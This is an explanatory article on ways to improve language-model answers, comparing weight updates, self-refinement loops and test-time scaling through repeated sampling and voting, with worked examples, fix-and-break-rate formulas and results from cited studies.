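# Updating a model's weights or refining its answer: self-improvement, self-refinement and test-time scaling compared

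## Weights, context and the three routes to a better answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it on vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. ChatGPT and Claude are products that let people converse with such a model.

There are two ways to get better answers from an existing model. One is to train it further, which changes its weights and produces a different model. The other is to keep the weights fixed and give the model more text to read, or more computation to use, before it answers.

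Three terms cover most of this work. Training-time self-improvement means changing a model's weights with data, rewards or targets that the model itself produced. Self-refinement means that a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed during use, criticises and rewrites its own answer. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning, more attempts, search or revision. Authors use all three terms loosely, most of all "self-improvement", which can refer to a new model in one paper and a second draft in the next. The difference matters in practice because a second draft helps only the person who asked, and only once, while a new model changes the answers everyone gets, including any faults introduced by training.

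### From a context to an answer

Write θ for the weights and x for the context, which is all the text a model has in front of it when it produces the next piece: instructions, the question, earlier drafts, the results of any tools. Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given x, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiply these probabilities along a whole answer y, consisting of tokens w₁ to wₙ, and the result is the probability of that answer:

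π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(w₁ | x) × π_θ(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × π_θ(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

So a model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question, rather than a single answer. Sampling means drawing one answer at random from that distribution, so asking the same question twice may give different answers. The temperature, a setting in the software, controls how much they differ. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples according to the model's own probabilities.

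We can try to improve an answer drawn from π_θ(y | x) in only three ways: by changing the weights θ, by changing the context x, or by sampling more or longer outputs. Nearly every method in this field uses one or more of these.

A frozen model carries nothing over from one request to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the earlier turns along with each new message, which works only while the text fits within the model's token limit. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family with a limit of 40,960 tokens for the question, any earlier draft and the new answer with all its reasoning.

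Answers vary from sample to sample, so one right answer proves little, and researchers report rates instead. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, which Wu and colleagues estimate by averaging over twelve samples per question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k even when p is small. However, pass@k counts a success whenever any sample is right, even if no one could identify that sample without the answer key.

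### What training changes

Training moves the weights in small steps. The trainer chooses a loss L(θ), a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text it ought to produce. For a target answer y* the usual choice is −log π_θ(y* | x). Calculus supplies the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss responds to a small change in it, and a gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

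θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, though practical optimisers also rescale the step for each weight separately. η is usually tiny. Wu and colleagues used 0.000005 and took 100 steps of 32 questions each. This is ordinary training if y* comes from a textbook, and training-time self-improvement if it comes from the model's own attempts. In both cases the step is the same and produces a new set of weights.

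A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. Developers save many during a training run, compare them and deploy one to users. A gradient step therefore affects users only after developers deploy a checkpoint that includes it. They can undo the change by returning to an older checkpoint, as long as that file still exists.

Changing billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + s·BA, where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, which Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, B and A together have about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. A change of weights ordinarily reaches every user of the model, but an operator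 can load the small LoRA file for one task or customer and leave it out for the next.

### One wrong answer, followed along each route

Wu and colleagues trace a problem from the 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition for school pupils. A stick of length 1 has one red end. Each split halves one piece, chosen at random with equal probability. The task is to find the average length of the piece with the red end after five splits.

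The right answer is 63/256, a little under a quarter. After n splits there are n + 1 pieces, so the next split hits the red one with probability 1/(n + 1), and on average its length is multiplied by (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The answer is the product of these factors over the five splits, which are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10. The model's most frequent answer was 1/10, which came from halving the average length of all the pieces before the last split, as though the red piece were typical and the last split were certain to hit it. With only two splits, that method gives 1/4, but the red piece is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1/2 long, which averages 3/8.

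Test-time scaling in its simplest form leaves both θ and x alone and draws again:

y₁, …, y_k ∼ π_θ(· | x), then return A(y₁, …, y_k)

Here A is any rule that turns many answers into one. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. Of eleven samples on the stick problem, three gave 1/10, two gave 1/32 (the length after five halvings of the same piece), two gave 63/256, and the other four each gave something else, so the vote returned 1/10. If the model's true success rate were two in eleven, a batch of eleven would contain at least one right answer about 89 per cent of the time, so pass@11 would be high on a question that the vote got wrong. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coverage, the chance that a correct answer is among the samples, from aggregation quality, which is whether the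 rule picks it out. On the stick problem, the samples included a correct answer but the vote didn't select it.

Self-refinement also keeps θ, but it feeds the last draft back into the context:

y_{t+1} ∼ π_θ(· | x, y_t)

In their version, Wu and colleagues give the model the whole visible solution from the previous round, present it neutrally as a previous attempt, and ask for an independent solution. They do not request the explicit criticism used in other versions. On the stick problem, the model's tenth attempt still ended in 1/10. In the eleventh, it replaced the averaging argument with the expected sum of the squared lengths of all the pieces. That sum starts at 1 and shrinks at each split by the same factor as the red piece, so the model got 63/256.

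Training keeps the question and changes the model:

y ∼ π_θ′(· | x)

Wu and colleagues trained the model so that its predictions without a draft in the context moved closer to the original model's predictions with one. In their main experiments, they trained on the competition's own questions, without the answers. This is test-time training, which means updating a deployed model's weights on the same inputs it is asked about. The trained model's first attempt at the stick problem was still wrong. Its second, with the first in the context, reached 63/256, and later attempts kept that answer. The new weights moved the correction from the eleventh attempt to the second, but a user who read only the first answer would have noticed no benefit. Wu and colleagues chose this example, and every answer in it is a random draw, so another run might have reached 63/256 earlier or later. The example shows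 how the routes work but is little evidence of how well they work.

### Why the three names are not three boxes

Self-refinement is a form of test-time scaling. The formulas for voting and refinement use the same weights θ, and both methods multiply the computation behind one answer. Eleven independent attempts and eleven successive ones use a similar amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues classify self-refinement as test-time scaling, and Wu and colleagues present their own refinement loop as a test-time scaling strategy. Zhang and colleagues call independent sampling parallel scaling. They call methods in which each state depends on the one before sequential scaling, and they include Self-Refine, the 2023 method that made the revision loop well known, in this group. Hybrid methods branch into several candidates, discard the weak ones and continue from the rest.

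The important distinction is whether a method changes the model's weights from θ to θ′. Training does, while test-time scaling, which includes refinement, voting, search and longer reasoning, does not. A system can combine the two by sampling or refining with trained weights, as the trained model did on the stick problem.

The label "test-time scaling" is also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues include a fourth kind, internal scaling, in which developers train a model M₀ into a new model M₁ that produces long reasoning on its own and determines when to stop. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning models that made the approach famous, belong here. Their survey of test-time methods therefore includes training on a model's own correct solutions and reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. The long reasoning does happen at test time, so it counts as test-time scaling, but it follows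 a separate training run that happened once and produced θ′. The user waits for the long answer, and somebody pays for it, every time.

### How the surveys sort the same methods

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, almost three quarters of them posted in 2026. They complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-evolve) hides quite different aims. A model that rereads its draft and fixes an error has the same name as an agent (a model running in a loop with tools) that rewrites its own code.

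To address this, they sort papers by what gets better. In 393 papers it is the system's behaviour in deployment, in 340 the model through a training phase, in 318 the evaluator that determines what counts as better, and in 139 the process of AI research itself. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. Within the deployment group, they order methods by how long the effect lasts. A refined answer lasts only for the episode, a weight update during use lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. The harness is everything around the weights that turns a model into a working system, such as prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. They acknowledge that the counts are rough, since a single annotator classified the papers with the help of keyword rules and the sample favours recent work.

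Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, instead sort methods by stage. A model acquires data, selects from it, is optimised, and then refines its output at inference, while answering; evaluation accompanies all four stages. They define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human supervision and in which each round builds on the last, so that it is "not a one-off refinement". Yet their inference stage includes majority voting, Self-Refine, prompt editing and memory, and majority voting alone does not meet the definition because no later round builds on the vote.

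Voting over a model's sampled answers is by itself only test-time scaling. It can become one step in a self-improvement loop if someone uses the good samples as training data for the next round.

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement more broadly, as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs. Under this definition, correcting a single answer counts. The disagreement over the term also affects how work is classified.

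| Method | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Do the weights change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A frozen model revises its answer | Deployment | Inference refinement | No |
| Weight updates on the questions users ask | Deployment, on the border with training | Inference refinement | Yes |
| A system edits its own prompts, memory or tools | Deployment | Inference refinement, with some changes to the scaffolding under model optimisation | No |
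| A model trains on its own data or rewards | Training | Model optimisation | Yes |

Test-time training is hard to classify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it falls on both sides of their boundary, because its updates persist as in training but are made for individual questions as in deployment. Yang and colleagues classify it as inference refinement because the updates are temporary, although elsewhere they describe that stage as leaving the parameters unchanged. Some of the updates are temporary, but gradient steps are not inherently so, and an operator who saves the updated weights has a new checkpoint like any other.

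A third survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the distinction between θ and θ′. It classifies self-improvement by whether the system modifies its weights, from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, or its scaffold (the survey's word for the harness), from Σ_t to Σ_{t+1}. It describes weight changes as slower and more stable, and scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to reverse. This is the most useful of the classifications for telling cases apart, but it leaves out the refinement of a single answer, which changes only the context, and only until the answer is complete.

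### Four questions to ask of any system

You can usually tell what a given system does by asking what changes, how long the change lasts, which users it affects, and what resources it requires and when, rather than by relying on its label.

A method can change the weights, the context, or text that the harness stores and inserts into later contexts. Stored text, such as a saved lesson or a skill file, affects a frozen model through the input x, as the question does. In the stick problem, voting changed none of these, refinement changed the context, and training changed the weights.

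How long a change lasts depends less on whether it is in the weights or the context than the ordering of Chen and colleagues suggests. It depends on whether anybody keeps the change. If an operator deletes a LoRA file after one question, that change to the weights lasts for one question, while a note that the harness reloads every morning can stay in use across several checkpoints. Most systems discard a refined answer, but it can persist if someone trains a model on it.

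An improvement can reach other people and other questions. The refined solution to the stick problem helps only with that problem. To see whether new weights also help with other questions, Wu and colleagues trained a model of about four billion weights on the 2026 HMMT questions and then tested it, with no further updates, on three other competitions. Average accuracy there rose from 65.28 to 68.33 per cent. The gain is modest, and all of it is in competition mathematics, but a draft in the context of one question could not have produced it.

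The vote and the refinement chain each took eleven attempts at one question, and the next question would take eleven more. The vote can run its attempts at the same time, but the chain has to finish each draft before starting the next, so the user waits longer for a similar amount of computation. Training does its extra computation before the model answers any questions. For the model with four billion weights, one update on the HMMT questions took about ten minutes and 1.12 million tokens on four H20 graphics processors, so 100 updates take nearly 17 hours. After that, a single attempt needs no extra round of generation, although the trained model still needed a second attempt on the stick problem.

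## Self-Refine: a frozen model revises its own draft

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method of self-refinement, which is also one of the simplest. A single frozen model writes a draft, criticises it and then rewrites it in response. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a model can find its own mistakes this way without outside help.

### The loop

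Self-Refine uses one model M and three prompts, one each for writing, criticising and rewriting. Each prompt contains a few worked examples of its step. Given a question x, the software runs

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

The first line produces a draft. The second sends the draft back to the same model for criticism. The third asks for a new draft, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the context so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, the first program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model's criticism is that the loop is slow and that a formula exists, so the second program computes n(n+1)/2 instead.

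The examples in the criticism prompt lead the model to write comments that identify a specific phrase or line and propose a specific change. The software stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or earlier if the criticism contains a signal that no more changes are needed. The model therefore has to find faults in a draft and recognise when there are none.

### Gains on seven tasks

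Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on three OpenAI models of the time. Each cell shows the score for a single answer, then the score with Self-Refine.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making a program faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
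| Making a program readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| School mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a text with 20 to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The average gain is about 20 points, but the points do not all measure the same thing. The mathematics score counts solved problems, and the last row measures how many of the given concepts appear. In the dialogue row, the two figures add up to 100 because a judge picked the better of two replies, so GPT-4's gain of 49 points means that the revised reply won about three times out of four. The judges were GPT-4 and the paper's authors, who did not know which reply was which.

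Scores barely changed on GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 school mathematics word problems, where a difference of 0.2 points is two or three questions. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. A wrong solution can look tidy when the error is confined to one line. When Madaan and colleagues used the known answers to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1 to 68.9 per cent and GPT-4's from 92.9 to 93.8.

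The quality of the criticism mattered on other tasks too. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and zero with none. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code by hand. In 33 per cent, the criticism misidentified the error's location, and in 61 per cent it suggested an unsuitable fix. In only 6 per cent was the criticism good but the revision bad.

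### Revision without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on reasoning, where the gains had been smallest. It uses "intrinsic self-correction" to mean revision guided only by the model's own judgement. In the experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the context, for up to two rounds. The questions came mainly from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 was tested on both sets in full, and the other three models on random samples of 200 questions from each. The table gives accuracy before revision and after two rounds.

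| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Every score fell. GPT-4-Turbo's losses come to two or three questions out of 200 and could be chance, but Llama-2's are too large for that. The wording of the prompt caused part of the drop. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2 fell to 43.5 per cent when asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0 per cent when asked to verify the answer. None of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain.

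They then explained why earlier papers had reported large improvements. Some had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent this way, but random guessing would do almost as well. Each question has five options, so a model that picked at random among those it had not yet tried would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9 per cent.

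Other gains came from weak first prompts. In the task with 20 to 30 given concepts, the original first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, while the criticism step prompted the model for the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts in one call, compared with 67.0 per cent for Self-Refine in seven calls. Revising these drafts with the Self-Refine prompts lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent. This undermines one of the seven results. Huang and colleagues allow that revision may still help with style or safety, where a model can judge its output more reliably than it can judge reasoning.

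### Fix rate and break rate

A revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let a be the accuracy before revision, f the fix rate (the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer) and b the break rate (the chance that it spoils a right one). Right answers after one revision are either old ones that survived or wrong ones that the model corrected:

a₁ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a = 0.60, f = 0.10 and b = 0.05. After revision, 0.57 of the answers are still right and the model has fixed another 0.04, so accuracy is 0.61. A wrong answer is twice as likely to be fixed as a right one is to be broken, but the model starts with more right answers than wrong ones, so the gain is only one percentage point.

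If the rates stay the same, each further round gives a_{t+1} = f + (1 − f − b)a_t. Accuracy settles at the level a* where the losses a*b equal the gains (1 − a*)f, which is

a* = f / (f + b)

In the example this is 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. The distance from the limit shrinks by the same factor every round:

a_t = a* + (1 − f − b)^t (a₀ − a*)

With a factor of 0.85, five rounds bring the model's accuracy to about 0.64. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that started at 0.80 with the same rates would drop to 0.78 after one round and keep falling towards 0.67. Revision helps only a model whose accuracy is below f/(f + b).

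This makes strong models hard to improve. GPT-4 started at 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, so revision could add at most 4.5 points. If revision also spoiled 5 per cent of the right answers, GPT-4 would lose 4.8 points and score slightly lower overall, even if it corrected every error.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced the two rates as a "confidence level" (1 − b) and a "critique score" (f). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula for repeated rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates of eight models from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The measured curves over five rounds followed the predictions closely. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the models still converged to the same final value. Their prompt asked the question again, and the model saw only its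 latest answer. Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the context, which gives the rates more room to change from round to round.

Published figures aren't always comparable, because papers count these changes in two ways. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for instance, defines its flip rates as shares of all answers, whereas f is a share of the initially wrong answers and b is a share of the initially right ones. In the example above, the flip rates would be 4 per cent for wrong to right and 3 per cent for right to wrong, although f is 10 per cent and b is 5 per cent.

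### What a verifier changes

A verifier is a check outside the model's own opinion, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a known answer. If the software stops as soon as a reliable verifier accepts an answer, right answers are never revised and b is zero. The limit f/(f + b) is then 1, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy climb to 100 per cent when they used the known answers in this way. But the formula overestimates accuracy on harder material because it treats all wrong answers as equally fixable. Suppose half of the wrong answers in the example have a fix rate of 0.20 and the model can never fix the rest. The average fix rate in the first round is still 0.10, but accuracy levels off at 0.80.

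Huang and colleagues accept this reply and recommend outside feedback wherever it exists. Code is the easiest case because a computer can run it. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues observe that almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as an execution result, a retrieved document or a solver. They call this a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable. Citing *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), they add that revision without outside feedback still helps somewhat when the model can recheck its draft against explicit, checkable constraints.

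In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to find faults from its ability to repair them. They gathered 1,000 problems from eleven fields, ranging from mathematics to law essays, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer passed only if the grader, GPT-4.1, judged that it met every item. Over five turns, 34 models revised their answers either unaided or with a list of the items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7 to 20.8 per cent unaided, and to 98.4 per cent with the list.

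The guided score overstates the model's ability, since the feedback comes from the same checklist that the grader uses. In a third condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist and revised by itself. Its score rose from 29.5 to 75.8 per cent, compared with a rise to 31.3 without the checklist. The model could evidently meet most of the grader's criteria once it knew them. But the checklist also describes the task more fully, so Huang and colleagues' objection applies again: a model given the checklist from the start might have needed much less revision.

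### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models often check their work and change course as they deliberate, but they are only slightly better than other models at revising their answers. In RefineBench, the proprietary reasoning models' unaided scores changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points over five turns, while most other models' scores fell. Gains also varied by field. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4, which gained only 0.8 points overall, improved clearly on AIME mathematics competition problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

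A second look may add little if the model reasons less when it revises. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 69.7 per cent shorter after the first turn, and by the third the model was mostly confirming its earlier answer. In the first revision, it changed about 6 per cent of its correct responses to incorrect ones and fixed about 3 per cent of the incorrect ones. In the second, those rates rose to about 43 and 14 per cent, so a forecast based on the first revision would have been far too low.

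In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can find the first faulty step in its own reasoning. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one step at a time. If a check rejects the final answer, the model picks out the first wrong step from the numbered list. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion weights on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They report gains of 20 to 40 per cent when the known answers served as the check. Restarting from error-free steps was two to four times as likely to succeed as restarting with the first error still in place.

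The gain disappeared when the model had to judge its own answers without access to the correct ones. The loop then broke 10.9 per cent of the right answers and fixed 6.2 per cent of the wrong ones. This puts the break-even accuracy, f/(f + b), at about 36 per cent, and a model that starts above that loses accuracy by revising. Samanta and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which the model judged nine times and revised only if all nine verdicts were negative. The break rate fell to 6.0 per cent and the fix rate to 3.5 per cent, so the break-even accuracy barely changed, at about 37 per cent.

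A rule for giving up did help. The software now returned the model's first answer if the model flagged an error but could not find a faulty step, or if it used up its rounds. In such runs, the loop had changed between half and three quarters of the correct first answers to wrong ones. With this rule, the method produced a net gain at nearly every round and beat Self-Refine on every model except the smallest. Samanta and colleagues concede that the method may be a well-organised form of trying again rather than genuine correction.

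Much of the harm from revision comes from false criticism. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models without extended reasoning spoiled 342 answers by revising and improved 233. In 69.6 per cent of the spoiled cases, the model had found fault with a right answer. The loss was 2.6 per cent on easy questions and 1.1 per cent on hard ones. The fix and break model would predict this difference if the fix and break rates were similar across the two groups, because there are more right answers to break on easy questions.

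### Feedback, or just another try?

A revision is also another attempt, which may succeed by luck. Madaan and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of a set of fresh drafts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a stricter comparison on code, with a placebo. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, attempted 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the retry prompt contained only the original task. In the other three, it contained the failed program plus one of the following: a bare notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

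The smallest model solved 56.6 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. Retrying with either the test output or the bare notice raised this to 68.8 per cent, while starting afresh raised it to 74.9 per cent. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a near-copy in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, against 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, because staying close to a better draft does less harm. At 7 billion weights, the four conditions were statistically tied, between 80.2 and 82.8 per cent.

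Verma's result is not an argument against verifiers, because all four conditions used the tests to decide when to stop. The benefit came from the accept-or-reject decision, and the accompanying explanation added nothing measurable. This may not hold for much larger models or for long programs, where starting over discards a lot of good work. There is even less reason to keep revising without external feedback. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) followed models through up to five passes on a set of test questions and reports that the useful information ran out after the first. The loop of Wu and colleagues, which solved the stick problem on the eleventh attempt, asks for an independent solution instead of a repair, which may reduce anchoring on the earlier answer.

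### What the user keeps and pays for

Self-Refine changes only the model's context, so the improvement benefits only the person who asked and normally ends with the conversation. Lasting improvement in a model's ability to revise requires training. SCoRe, for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers.

Self-Refine needs extra computation for every question. Four rounds take up to nine model calls, one for the first draft and two for each round, and the later calls are longer because the prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. In Verma's experiment, the smallest model solved fewer tasks when it diagnosed its failures before each retry than when it simply started again, even though it generated 345,000 tokens instead of 63,000.

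## More computation per answer: repeated sampling, voting and longer reasoning

The smallest model in Verma's experiment solved the most tasks when it retried from scratch, without the failed program in its context. In repeated sampling, the model makes independent attempts without revising any of them, and the software chooses among them at the end. Extra samples raise coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, far more than they help the software pick out a right one.

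### How coverage grows

The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies to a single question. At p = 0.05 it gives 40 per cent for ten samples and 99.4 per cent for a hundred.

Because a test set mixes easy and hard questions, its coverage can grow much more slowly than the average p suggests. If p is 0.2 on every question, ten samples cover 89 per cent of the questions. If p is 0.4 on half of them and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten samples cover just under 50 per cent, and further sampling cannot raise coverage above 50 per cent.

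Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They drew N samples for each problem, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

They then averaged this over the problems. The models are small or old by 2026 standards, but the size of the effect is still striking.

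| Model and task | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH word problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

SWE-bench Lite consists of real bug reports from software projects, and the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 per cent of them. The 56 per cent counts a bug as fixed if any of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. The Pythia figure needs even more caution, because MATH grading checks only the final answer, and a model with 160 million weights that guesses 10,000 times will presumably hit many short answers by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem, and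 found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent of them.

Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a similar number of points. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. The fit is rougher than those researchers have found for training. Repeated sampling also doesn't help when a model is too weak for the task. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

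### What a vote finds

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer from these samples: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent correct.

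Voting stops improving once there are enough samples for the most common answer to win almost every time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers are split evenly among six different mistakes. In 100 samples, the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 10. The vote is right more than 90 per cent of the time with 25 samples and more than 99.9 per cent with 100.

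On another question the model is again right 40 per cent of the time, but 45 per cent of the time it makes a tempting error that leads to one particular wrong answer, and the remaining 15 per cent of its answers are scattered. Because that wrong answer is more common than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote less accurate. A vote over 100 samples is right about 29 per cent of the time, a vote over 1,000 about 4 per cent, and a vote over 10,000 less than once in ten million.

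Coverage is the same in both cases, with ten samples containing a right answer 99.4 per cent of the time. But the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, so its score on a test set levels off at the share of questions where that answer is right. Samples beyond the first hundred or so mostly add rare right answers, which raise coverage without changing which answer wins.

Voting works well and needs few samples when the model's most common answer is usually right. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K from the original work on self-consistency. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), a Llama model with three billion weights scored 80 per cent on GSM8K with four samples and 84 per cent with eight, the same score as the larger GPT-4o-mini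 achieved with one.

Attempts to improve on the plain vote have had less success. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes 21 runs of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on 50 olympiad-level problems. Single samples were right about 69 per cent of the time, and voting helped. Varying the prompts, tuning the temperature and mixing strategies did not improve on voting alone. The same system scored from 34 to 42 in different runs, so a gain of two or three problems in one run would have been weak evidence of improvement.

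### What a check finds

A reliable verifier can pick out one right answer among thousands of wrong ones, so higher coverage directly raises the score. Proof checkers come close to this ideal, but software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same program from run to run. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the problem's own tests.

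Tests that accept some wrong programs also limit what sampling can achieve. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept all of those and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 programs, the tests accept 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted programs are right. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the tests accept at least one program, but it doesn't change that proportion.

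When no outside check exists, a trained model can judge the answers instead. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) used a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, and raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on 500 MATH problems from 43.8 to 65.4 per cent. The system also varied how much it explored for each question, so better selection explains only part of the gain.

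### Independent or successive attempts

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent samples beat chains of successive attempts, even though a model in a chain could always ignore its earlier solutions and so ought to do at least as well. They tested Qwen3 models, smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Google's Gemini 2.5 on the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 167 programming problems. They combined the independent samples by a vote in mathematics and by tests in programming, and compared them with chains of up to eight solutions. In mathematics, the request "Please re-answer" worked better than an instruction to find problems and fix them.

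One possible reason is that a vote chooses the final answer from independent samples, whereas a chain returns its last solution. Gu and colleagues therefore applied the same selection rules to the solutions in the chains. In programming this narrowed the gap, because some chains had found a correct solution and then replaced it with a wrong one, but a gap remained. In mathematics, the gap persisted even when they assumed a perfect judge selected the answer, so the chains must have reached the right answer on fewer questions.

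Longer contexts were not the cause either. When Gu and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2 per cent of the problems with single samples, compared with 62.2 per cent without the padding. With the best of eight samples, chosen using the full set of tests, it solved 77.8 per cent with or without the padding.

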